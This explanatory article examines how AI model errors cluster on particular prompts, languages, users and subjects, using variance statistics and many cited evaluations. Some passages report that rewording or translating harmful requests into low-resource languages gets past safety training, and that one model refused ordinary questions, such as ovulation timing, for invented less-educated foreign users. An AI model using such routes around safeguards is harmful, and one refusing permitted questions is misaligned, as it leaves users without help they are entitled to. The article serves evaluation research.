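# How AI failures cluster, and what average error rates hide

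## What does an average error rate leave out?

An error rate is the share of a model's answers that fail. Developers often use one to sum up the performance of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, 1% of a model's answers might be wrong on a mathematics test, or 0.1% might be harmful on a safety test. The error rate is an average over many questions, and often over several answers to each, so two models can have the same error rate and fail in very different ways. One might occasionally fail on any question, while the other answers nearly all questions well every time but always fails on a small set. Statisticians and reliability engineers have dealt with problems like this for decades, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their methods.

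A prompt is the text a model receives, such as a question or an instruction. The model writes its reply one word or piece of a word at a time, usually picking each at random according to probabilities it has just computed, so the same prompt can produce a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Each reply is called a sampled answer. A grader decides whether the answer counts as a failure. The grader may be a person, a program with an answer key, or another language model.

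The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the share of answers to a prompt x that would fail if we kept sampling indefinitely. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls it the elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calls it query risk. The error rate is the mean of p(x) over all prompts, written m = E[p(x)].

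To average over "all prompts", somebody has to choose which prompts count and how often each one turns up. This is the prompt distribution. For instance, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) take a school mathematics problem, generate about 100,000 versions of it with different names and numbers, and give every version equal weight. A company with a chatbot would care more about what its customers type. The same model can have quite different error rates on these two sets of prompts.

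### Two sources of chance

A model's test score depends on chance in two ways, through which questions are on the test and which answers the model samples. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The score on each question is then the average the model would get over endless attempts at it, plus a random remainder that depends on the particular answer. Sampling more answers to the same questions averages away the remainder, but only adding more questions reduces the error that comes from which questions were drawn.

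Developers can also make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how readily the model picks less likely words. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely word. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The average score stays at 50%, but the model now gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. If the chances are instead spread evenly from one third to 1, the average rises from 67% to 75%. So p(x) depends on the model's settings as well as the model itself, and a rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

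The grader can add a third source of chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models graded answers to 29 questions over 50 trials, and 44.7% of the variance in the scores came from the graders' own randomness. Grading errors can distort the apparent pattern of failure as well as the rate. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of answers at random makes a perfect model appear to fail every question 1% of the time, while a mistake in the answer key makes it appear to fail one question every time. The example below assumes a perfect grader.

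### Two models with an error rate of 1%

Model A has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the other 99%. Both models are simplified extremes, and both have an error rate of exactly 1%.

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random and collects one answer to each. Model A has a 1% chance of failing on any given prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Either way, each answer has a 1% chance of being a failure. Because the draws are independent, the number of failures follows the same binomial distribution for both models, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.1. Most tests will have between 4 and 16 failures.

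The models have the same distribution of possible failure counts, not just the same average. No analysis of the failure count will therefore show which model produced it, even if the test uses 100,000 prompts instead of 1,000. Somebody who read the failing prompts might be able to tell, by noticing that the prompts were all in Welsh or all about tax, but this works only if they have something visible in common.

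Asking each question more than once settles the matter. With ten answers per prompt, the chance that a given prompt shows at least one failure from model A is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. For model B it is 1%. Over 1,000 prompts the expected results are:

| Failures in ten answers | Prompts, model A | Prompts, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 904 | 990 |
| 1 | 91 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.1 | 0 |
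| 10 | practically 0 | 10 |

With ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, both models still produce about 100 failures in 10,000 answers. Model A's failures are spread over about 96 prompts, nearly always one per prompt, while model B's are all on about ten prompts that it fails every time. Even two answers per prompt would show the difference, because model B would fail both times on about one prompt in 100, and model A on one in 10,000.

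Suppose two models each have an average error rate of 1% on a developer's test. Model A fails at random on 1% of attempts at any prompt, while model B fails every time on a particular 1% of the test prompts. A user who gets a bad answer from model A can usually get a good one by trying again, but retrying doesn't help with model B. Model A's error rate also stays at 1% on any set of prompts, whereas model B's depends on how often people send the prompts it fails on. If customers send those prompts twice as often as the test did, the error rate rises to 2%, and for a customer who sends nothing else it is 100%.

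### How alike are two answers to the same prompt?

Real models fall between A and B, and a standard piece of statistics gives their position. Score a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The variance of a single score, for a random prompt and a random answer, is m(1 − m), and it splits exactly into two parts:

m(1 − m) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first part is the randomness of answers to a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts. The second measures how much the failure probability differs from one prompt to another. The first equals m − E[p²] and the second equals E[p²] − m², so they add up to the total, m − m². Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction variance and data variance. Both models have a total of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, all of it in the first part for model A and all of it in the second for model B.

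Dividing the second part by the total gives the within-prompt correlation:

ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

The correlation ρ is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. It measures how strongly the scores of two separate answers to the same prompt are correlated, and statisticians call it the intraclass correlation. If one answer to a prompt fails, the chance that a second answer to that prompt also fails is m + ρ(1 − m), where m is the average error rate. That chance is 1% for model A and 100% for model B. For a model with the same error rate and a correlation of one half, it is about 50%.

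Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation for agents, meaning language models that use tools such as web search and work through a task in several steps. They ran most questions 64 times. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. They also describe two imaginary agents that both get 73% of tasks right but have correlations of 0.66 and 0.30. By the formula above, the first would fail again on about 75% of the tasks it had just failed, and the second on about 49%.

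Following a convention from medical research, the paper labels a correlation of 0.75 or more "good reliability", and by that standard model B is perfectly reliable. The label means that one run is a good guide to the next, which is little help to a user whose task fails every time.

Wang's results point to a similar middle position. Wang grouped models of similar accuracy and measured how often each question got a correct answer. The success rates roughly fit a U-shaped Beta(1 − m, m) distribution, where m is the average error rate, with most questions near 0 or 1. The variance of this distribution is exactly half of m(1 − m), which implies a correlation of one half between answers to the same question. More accurate models tended to have more sharply two-peaked distributions, which would raise the correlation. These results come only from tests of correctness, and harmful or dishonest answers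 may well follow a different pattern.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures something closely related to the correlation, the fraction of a model's error that is inconsistent from one attempt to the next. If answers can only pass or fail, this fraction is one minus E[p²]/m, which is the chance that a second answer succeeds after a first has failed. It is 0.99 for model A and 0 for model B. The fraction can differ from that chance when there are many ways to be wrong. A model that gives a different wrong answer every time has a failure probability of 1, like model B on its bad prompts, but it would count as inconsistent on the multiple-choice tests the paper uses.

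Ignoring the correlation also makes a test look more precise than it is. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. Mustahsan and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 53 questions from the easiest GAIA level 64 times each and got 22.7% right. Treating those 3,392 answers as independent would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. They report a margin of 8.7 points, which fits a calculation from the 53 per-question averages.

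The correlation depends on the prompts as much as on the model. A test that mixes trivial questions with impossible ones will produce a high correlation for almost any model. Two models can also have the same error rate and correlation but fail in different ways. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in a thousand and has a 0.9% chance of failing on each of the others, while a second fails about 11% of the time on 9% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have an error rate of 1% and a correlation of about 0.10, but only the first has prompts on which it always fails. To see this difference, a tester needs the failure distribution, the full spread of p(x) over prompts.

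### Three things people call a tail

Discussions of rare AI failures are full of the word "tail", and it refers to at least three different situations.

Sometimes an average error rate comes from a few prompts with a high failure probability, as with model B. Jones and colleagues write that much of the risk after release often comes from the prompts with the largest elicitation probabilities. Kim and colleagues found a case where a single number in a mathematics problem appeared in about 82% of one model's failures.

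A low average error rate can also mean that many prompts each have a tiny but nonzero chance of failure. Angell and colleagues put 313 clearly harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% had produced at least one. This figure is sensitive to grading errors, because a grader that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would by itself put about 63% of requests into that group. False alarms probably don't explain most of the result, since the same grader gave a figure of only 17.9% for another model, Olmo-3-7B. Probabilities this small add up when a model is widely used. If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, a model that receives a million prompts a day will give one such answer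 a day on average.

The third use concerns how much damage failures do, not how they are spread over prompts. Suppose 999 failures cost $10 each and one costs $10 million. The average cost is about $10,010, and the one large failure accounts for 99.9% of the total. A tester whose sample missed it would report an average of $10. Model A could have this kind of tail even though it is equally likely to fail on every prompt.

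"Heavy-tailed" is a technical term that applies to only some of this. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart remark that five people from different fields would probably give five different definitions. They call a quantity X heavy-tailed if, for every positive number μ, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) has no upper limit as x grows. Informally, very large values are more common than any exponential curve would allow.

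Because p(x) is a probability, its chance of exceeding 1 is zero. That is below every exponential curve, so by this definition no distribution of failure probabilities, including model B's, is heavy-tailed. The term applies to quantities with no practical upper limit, such as financial losses or, in one of the book's examples, the number of households that lose power in a blackout. The mean of p(x) always exists and lies between 0 and 1. Nair and colleagues point out that data on heavy-tailed quantities, by contrast, often fit distributions with infinite variance, and sometimes ones with an infinite mean, in which case the sample average does not converge however much data is collected.

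Researchers can remove the ceiling of 1 on probabilities by transforming them. Jones and colleagues use the score −log(−log p), which stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999999 becomes 13.8. Even so, they fit an exponential curve to the highest scores, which is just on the light side of the boundary between light and heavy tails.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use "heavy tailed" more loosely, to mean that many success probabilities are close to zero. Their data cover mathematics problems and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training. A success probability near zero means that the model nearly always fails on a mathematics problem but hardly ever fails on a jailbreak prompt, where success is the attacker's. If p is the success probability,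 the average number of attempts needed for a first success is 1/p. This number has no upper limit, and the many values of p near zero give it a heavy tail in the strict sense.

"Concentrated" is usually the better word for failure probabilities themselves. It means that a small share of prompts accounts for a large share of failures, without assuming anything about extreme values. In model B, 1% of prompts account for all the failures, while in model A any 1% of prompts account for 1% of the failures.

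## Do a model's errors gather on particular prompts?

A model's errors often gather on particular prompts, at least where researchers have looked closely. The most detailed measurements come from school arithmetic. Kim and colleagues used nine word problems as templates to generate sets of about 100,000 versions. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist; gpt-oss-20b, set to reason only briefly; and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each version, they took several answers and recorded a failure if the most common answer was wrong or there was a tie.

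In three of the templates, a single value of one number turned up in more than four fifths of a model's failures:

| Model | Problem | Value | Share of failures | Even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mixing sugar and water in a ratio | 1 part water | 86% | 7% (1 of 15 values) |
| gpt-oss-20b | Counting a juggler's blue balls | 2/7 are blue | 82% | 3% (1 of 31) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Harvesting fruit from a field | 35 units of land | 81% | 11% (1 of 9) |

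Qwen kept converting cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't call for. In one example, gpt-oss worked out two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini had trouble multiplying 35 by 43. Changing the names, drinks or places in a problem made little difference.

A single value in a prompt can account for most of a model's failures even if the model rarely fails on it. When Qwen took the majority of eight answers, its error rate on the sugar problem was 0.074%. If 86% of those failures fell on one fifteenth of the prompts, the error rate on those prompts was only about 1%. By contrast, the published error rates imply that Gemini failed on about half of the versions of the fruit problem that contain the product 35 × 43, which appears in only one in 540 versions.

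### Measuring the distance from an even spread

Kim and colleagues summarise concentration with the total variation distance. For a number that can take n values, with a share fᵢ of the failures at value i, it is

D = ½ Σ |fᵢ − 1/n|

This is the fraction of failures that would have to move to other values to make the spread even. It is 0 when the spread is even and 1 − 1/n when every failure has the same value, where n is the number of possible values. For the fruit-size field, it is roughly 0.81 − 0.11, or 0.70.

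The paper lists the features with the largest distances for each of 17 model-template pairs. The top distance ranges from 0.21 to 0.98 and is above 0.5 in 14 pairs. It reaches 0.9 in only six, although Kim and colleagues write that it does in most. The lowest top distance was for Gemini on a problem about popcorn, which it failed 2.6% of the time. Failures were generally more concentrated where they were rarer.

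Part of that pattern arises simply because there are few failures. A single failure always gives the maximum distance, since it can only have one value. With 16 answers per vote, Qwen failed on only about 20 versions of the sugar problem, and its largest distance was 0.94, for a number with 50 possible values. Twenty failures scattered at random over 50 values would already give a distance of about 0.67. The observed 0.94 is well above that, but by much less than it is above zero.

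### Why voting sharpens the pattern

All these figures describe a model's answers after a majority vote, which removes a lot of random error. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of failing on 1% of prompts and a 5% chance on the rest. With one answer per prompt, its error rate is about 5.6%, and the risky prompts account for only 11% of failures. If the model instead answers each prompt 15 times, and a failure means at least eight wrong answers, it fails on the risky prompts 79% of the time and on the others about twice in ten million. The error rate drops to 0.8%, and practically all of the failures are on the risky 1%.

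Kim and colleagues saw this on a problem about fog covering a city, where Qwen's error rate fell from 0.18% with four votes to 0.02% with 16, and the top distance rose from 0.63 to 0.91. About seven in eight failures disappeared, although some of those that disappeared were ties, which are common with only four votes. On the fruit problem, Qwen's error rate fell only from 0.44% to 0.31%, so most of those failures persisted. A chatbot user normally gets one answer and no vote, so they will see more scattered errors than the headline figures indicate.

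The evidence also covers only one kind of task and three small models. The analysis includes 17 of the 27 pairs, because in the other ten the model failed too rarely to analyse. Those ten are the most reliable cases, and nobody knows whether their failures would gather in the same way. The templates can also reveal patterns only in the features they vary.

### The same request, 10,000 times

Harmful answers seem to be possible on a much larger share of prompts. Angell and colleagues took their 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and used them without any jailbreak. For all five models, they compared one answer at temperature zero, known as a greedy answer, with 10,000 randomly sampled ones:

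| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model looks safer can depend on the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 it had done so for more. This can happen when one model has a moderate failure probability on a few prompts and another has a tiny one on many. A model that fails 10% of the time on a tenth of prompts looks worse after one answer per prompt than a model that fails 0.1% of the time on half of them, but much better after 10,000.

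Harmful answers could still be concentrated on a few requests, because the 74% figure includes every request that got a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, whether that happened once or half the time. Suppose five of the 313 requests get a harmful answer half the time, another 227 get one once in 1,000 attempts, and the rest never do. After 10,000 samples each, about 74% of requests would have produced a harmful answer, but the five worst would account for 92% of the harmful answers. Angell and colleagues tested only small models that don't reason before answering, and relied on another model to label the answers.

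### How much does the wording matter?

Angell and colleagues also had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to get around safety training, but they often changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The worst rewording of one request for help spreading prejudice raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability from about one in eight million to 28%. Even if the other 24 rewordings never produced a harmful answer, the average over all 25 would be 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording.

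That example compares an original with the worst of 25 versions, so it overstates the effect of a typical rewording. Some paraphrases may also have shifted the meaning slightly. Probabilities as low as one in eight million are far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary samples. The high estimates are better supported, because ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers sooner.

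Researchers disagree about how much wording matters on tests of correctness. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under changes that should not affect the meaning, such as different instructions or answer labels. The models' scores varied and overlapped so much that there was often no clear winner, and someone could have chosen a wording to support the ranking they preferred.

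Some of models' apparent sensitivity to how a prompt is written comes from bad grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. With a rigid automatic scoring method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model graded the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point.

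Average accuracy can stay almost constant while the set of questions a model fails changes. The averages support Hua and colleagues' conclusion that models are more robust than people had thought, but their human check shows more movement on individual questions. Human graders looked at answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, given under 12 versions of the instructions. On 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some versions and wrong under others. For a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 48%. The models always picked the most likely word, so random sampling can't explain the changes.

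Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions around each question. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reworded the questions themselves, and two models with about 7 billion parameters lost 6 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. Some answers went from wrong to right, but more went the other way. A paraphrase can make a question vaguer or harder, which may explain part of the loss.

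### The case for randomness

The best evidence that many errors are random comes from Hägele and colleagues. They gave models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini a set of science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, each at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that varied from one attempt to the next. Even among answers to the same question, the longer half was less consistent, though about as accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones.

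Critics have questioned what this shows about the models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers a different explanation for the result within single questions. A short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can justify more. The link between length and inconsistency would then come from the questions. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM points out that the random share of the error doesn't measure its size, so a model that hardly ever errs can still have a random share close to 100%.

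Hägele and colleagues measure whether a model fails consistently on a given question, which doesn't show whether its failures are concentrated on a few questions. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. Its overall error rate is 1%, and 90% of its error counts as random by their measure, yet all its failures are on that tenth of the prompts.

Kim and colleagues give an example of a prompt on which Qwen had a persistent weakness but was about as likely to be right as wrong on any one attempt. The prompt described some fish attached to a 1,276-foot dolphin and asked what percentage of the dolphin's length they made up. The correct answer was exactly 25%. Three of Qwen's first seven answers were right, and the other four were 24.75, 24.7, 24.73 and 24.72.

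A second argument for randomness comes from how language models work. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, propose that mistakes on long, repetitive tasks come from many small errors that add up. When a language model predicts the next word, a mechanism called attention weights the earlier parts of the text by how much they matter. If attention is slightly off at every step, the total error grows with the length of the task, and the model gives a wrong answer once the total crosses a threshold.

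Their formula for accuracy depends on the length c and two fitted numbers: a noise rate r and the number q of different directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. Accuracy is nearly perfect on short tasks, then falls quickly as they get longer. If each step instead had an independent chance of going wrong, accuracy would fall from the start, and Raju and Netrapalli report that this simpler formula fits poorly.

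The tests covered three models and eight tasks, such as reversing lists and multiplying long numbers, with 200,000 prompts in total. The formula fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for different lengths. The formula worked again when the prompt forced the model to follow one method.

This is good evidence about how failures depend on length, but it can't show whether they are random on a given prompt. The 200,000 prompts were all different, and the formula averages over all inputs of the same length. The formula would fit equally well if every sum either always failed or always succeeded. It also implies that most failures fall on the longest tasks, but length can't explain Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's trouble with 35 × 43, because 35 × 44 is just as long.

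### Telling a weak spot from noise

The simplest way to check a failure is to run the same prompt again. If a model fails at random on 0.1% of attempts, ten new answers to a prompt that has just failed have only a 1% chance of including another failure. If the model fails on that prompt half the time, the chance is 99.9%. The tester shouldn't count the original failure, because it is the reason they picked the prompt. Someone should also check the answer key for mistakes.

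A model may keep failing on one prompt yet answer similar prompts correctly. To check, a tester can change one feature of the prompt at a time and collect several answers to each version. If the failures continue when the names change but stop when 2/7 becomes 3/7, the fraction probably matters. The rewording results suggest that some failures will depend so closely on wording that the model often fails on one phrasing and almost never on another.

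Small samples easily produce false patterns. Suppose each prompt contains a number with 15 equally likely values, and a model fails on five prompts at random. There is a 53% chance that at least two of the failures share a value, and about a one in 50,000 chance that all five do. A tester who looks through dozens of prompt features will probably find one that seems to matter, so a suspected pattern needs a test on new prompts.

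Failures that look alike can come from dissimilar prompts. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that a model's errors within a particular use, such as contract review, fall into a small number of recurring types. In one of their examples, a programming benchmark, two error types made up 86% of failures across 14 models. But one of those types, AssertionError, usually means only that the program gave the wrong result, so it reveals very little about which programming tasks will fail.

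### Can testers spot weak spots in advance?

Nobody has a reliable way to predict narrow weak spots. On their project page, Kim and colleagues say they have no prior explanation for the concentration they found. Qwen's errors on unit conversions make some sense in hindsight, but it is hard to see why anyone would have picked out 35 × 43 beforehand.

Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to do similarly on individual questions, so a question that one model gets wrong is a reasonable one to try on another. This probably works better for questions that are hard for most models than for one model's quirks. With eight votes per version, neither gpt-oss nor Gemini failed on any of the roughly 100,000 versions of the sugar problem that exposed Qwen's weakness.

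A model's own behaviour can also give some warning of errors. Accuracy tends to be lower on long tasks and when the model reasons at length. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that were more confident in their answers were less sensitive to rewording, so low confidence might point to prompts where rewording could change the answer. These signs identify broad groups of prompts, and the model may still handle most of them well.

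The alternative is to search for failures and then look for what they have in common. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes an automated system that generates new test questions and groups the ones a model gets wrong. Models with higher error rates tended to have more groups of failures, with a correlation of 0.86. This may partly reflect the method, since a larger number of failures is easier to divide into many groups.

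## Do errors fall more heavily on some users and subjects?

Some groups of people get many more errors than others, and researchers measured this in simpler systems before today's language models existed. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classified people as male or female from photographs, using a new collection balanced by sex and skin type. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Existing test collections made such a gap hard to see because about 80% of the faces in one and 86% in another were lighter-skinned. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test, a program that misclassifies 34.7% of them and 0.8% of everyone else has an overall error rate of only 2.5%.

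Testers can only compare groups they have labels for. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC, the chance that it gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without a drain.

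A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain, which kept the overall score high. A radiologist noticed the problem by looking through the model's mistakes. An automatic method that sorted the X-rays into clusters also found it. In a cluster with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in a cluster with few. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes the same difficulty in current medical imaging, where the groups that matter often don't match the information developers have about each image.

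### Descriptions of the user

Language models can answer the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with a short self-introduction from an invented user in front. This table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model got right in one of their experiments:

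| Invented user | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| Highly educated American | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Highly educated Iranian | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| Less educated American | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Less educated Iranian | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points with the less educated Iranian's introduction, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama did almost as badly with the highly educated American's introduction as with the less educated Iranian's, so any introduction may have lowered its accuracy. On a test of common misconceptions, though, Llama did better with the less educated Iranian's introduction than with none.

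Some of Claude's lost accuracy came from refusals, which don't count as correct. Across both tests, it refused 3.6% of questions with no introduction and 10.9% when the introduction described a less educated foreign user. In one case it wouldn't tell such a user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it answered correctly without the introduction.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the invented users were caricatures. One begins by saying he comes from "small village in Russia, not much school there". In another of their experiments, Claude scored about 80% on the same science questions after different introductions from less educated Iranians, so roughly ten points depended on details other than education and country. Few real users introduce themselves like this, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations may have similar information. All three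 models are also more than two years old.

More recently, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real requests from Chinese users for help with writing. A model translated the requests into English at different levels of fluency, and the researchers tested them on 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A one-point improvement in one aspect of a prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, went with an improvement of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the answer, on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with an improvement of about 0.21 points.

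These effects are modest, and not all of them concern the quality of the English. The study's measure of fluency includes how fully a prompt develops its ideas, so a low-scoring prompt may simply give the model less information. Among prompts with similar meanings, Zhou and colleagues found that those with better grammar got slightly worse answers.

### Differences between languages

Two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely across languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in English and eight other languages. The translations were checked by 23 physicians and other medical experts. On the questions with fixed answers, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65% across the nine languages. Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six, while Gemma's was 9.7 points lower. These figures imply that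 those three languages accounted for about half of Qwen's errors and about 40% of Gemma's.

Even an average over three languages can hide large differences between them. Across all 14 models, accuracy was on average 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same gap as for Japanese and Chinese. The gap was 15.4 points for Swahili and 28.9 points for Zulu.

The gap was much smaller for the strongest models. For the five proprietary ones, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu was 1.9 to 5.5 points lower than in the other languages. GPT-5.4 had no gap on questions that required a written answer. Some other recent tests still show large differences. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through several languages and back to the original. On the African and South American languages,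 Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next best model scored 43.7. On a grammar test in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), Gemma 4 scored 98.9% in the languages with the most training data. In the languages with the least, every model scored between 60% and 69%, where guessing would give 50%.

Averages over many languages can hide a gap like this. *M-GATE* (2026) criticises existing tests for leaving out languages with little data or reporting them only as part of an average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% on a general knowledge test in 42 languages, and notes that the model's output quality varies by language. A model could reach that average by scoring 94.8% in 41 languages and 60% in the other.

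Switching languages, like rewording the instructions, can change which questions a model gets right while barely changing its average. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 answered 433 engineering questions in Persian and English. None was significantly more accurate in one language than in the other, but each got 14% to 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Random sampling may account for some of these differences.

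### Safety in other languages

Safety training doesn't carry over fully from one language to another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data raised their success rate against one widely used model from under 1% to 79%. Recent gaps look smaller, although the tests aren't directly comparable. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but 35 unsafe answers (9.3%) to 375 prompts in five other languages.

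Government institutes from several countries ran a larger test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were usually slightly less safe in the nine other languages than in English, though all scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. The pattern depended on the kind of harm. On requests for private information, the models did worse in English than in several other languages, by as much as 14 points for one model. On jailbreaks in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, people judged only about half of at least one model's answers acceptable.

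The language of a request seems to affect agents too. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models that could fetch web pages. On average, the models agreed to fetch a page for 46.9% of harmful requests in English and 67.4% of those in other languages. Every model had a higher average in the other languages than in English.

### Medicine, law and chemistry

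Comparing a model's performance across subjects is harder, because tests in different subjects aren't equally difficult. The result can also depend on how a test counts failures. According to figures quoted from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5, the model met 92.0% of the grading criteria on a set of legal tasks, but met every criterion on only 16.9% of them. It scored 62.7% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Law therefore looks much easier than medicine by the first legal score and much harder by the second.

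Depending on the questions, a model's scores can differ as much within a subject as they do between many subjects. In the same figures, Mythos 5 scored 90.1% on organic chemistry, but 64.3% after Anthropic added harder problems. On a set of biology problems, the newer Mythos 5.1 solved 90.3% of those that human experts could solve and 44.1% of those they couldn't.

A fairer comparison gives several models, or a model and human experts, the same questions in each subject. If they all do worse on the legal questions, those questions are probably harder, but if one model falls behind the others only on law, it more likely has a weakness there.

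### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap between groups can come from the model, the questions or the grader, and each calls for a different check.

A shortage of training data is the obvious explanation for gaps in accuracy between languages. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested six leading models on questions about Nigerian statistics in five languages. Accuracy was highest in English, followed by Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, and this order matches the amount of text on the web in each language. The ranking doesn't show whether the models lacked the facts or had trouble with the language. If a model can answer a question in English but not in Yorùbá, it has learned the fact. *NaijaFacts* therefore also asked questions in each language but requested the answers in English. If accuracy recovers, the model's difficulty was in writing the answer in the language of the question.

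Testers can give every group the same questions to rule out difficulty as the cause of a gap. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) kept the question and the correct answer fixed and changed only the language of the passage the model read. The average gap between English and 16 other languages was 0.077, but only 0.016 remained after allowing for the gap in Portuguese, which has plenty of training data. Most of the loss therefore seems to come with any switch from English.

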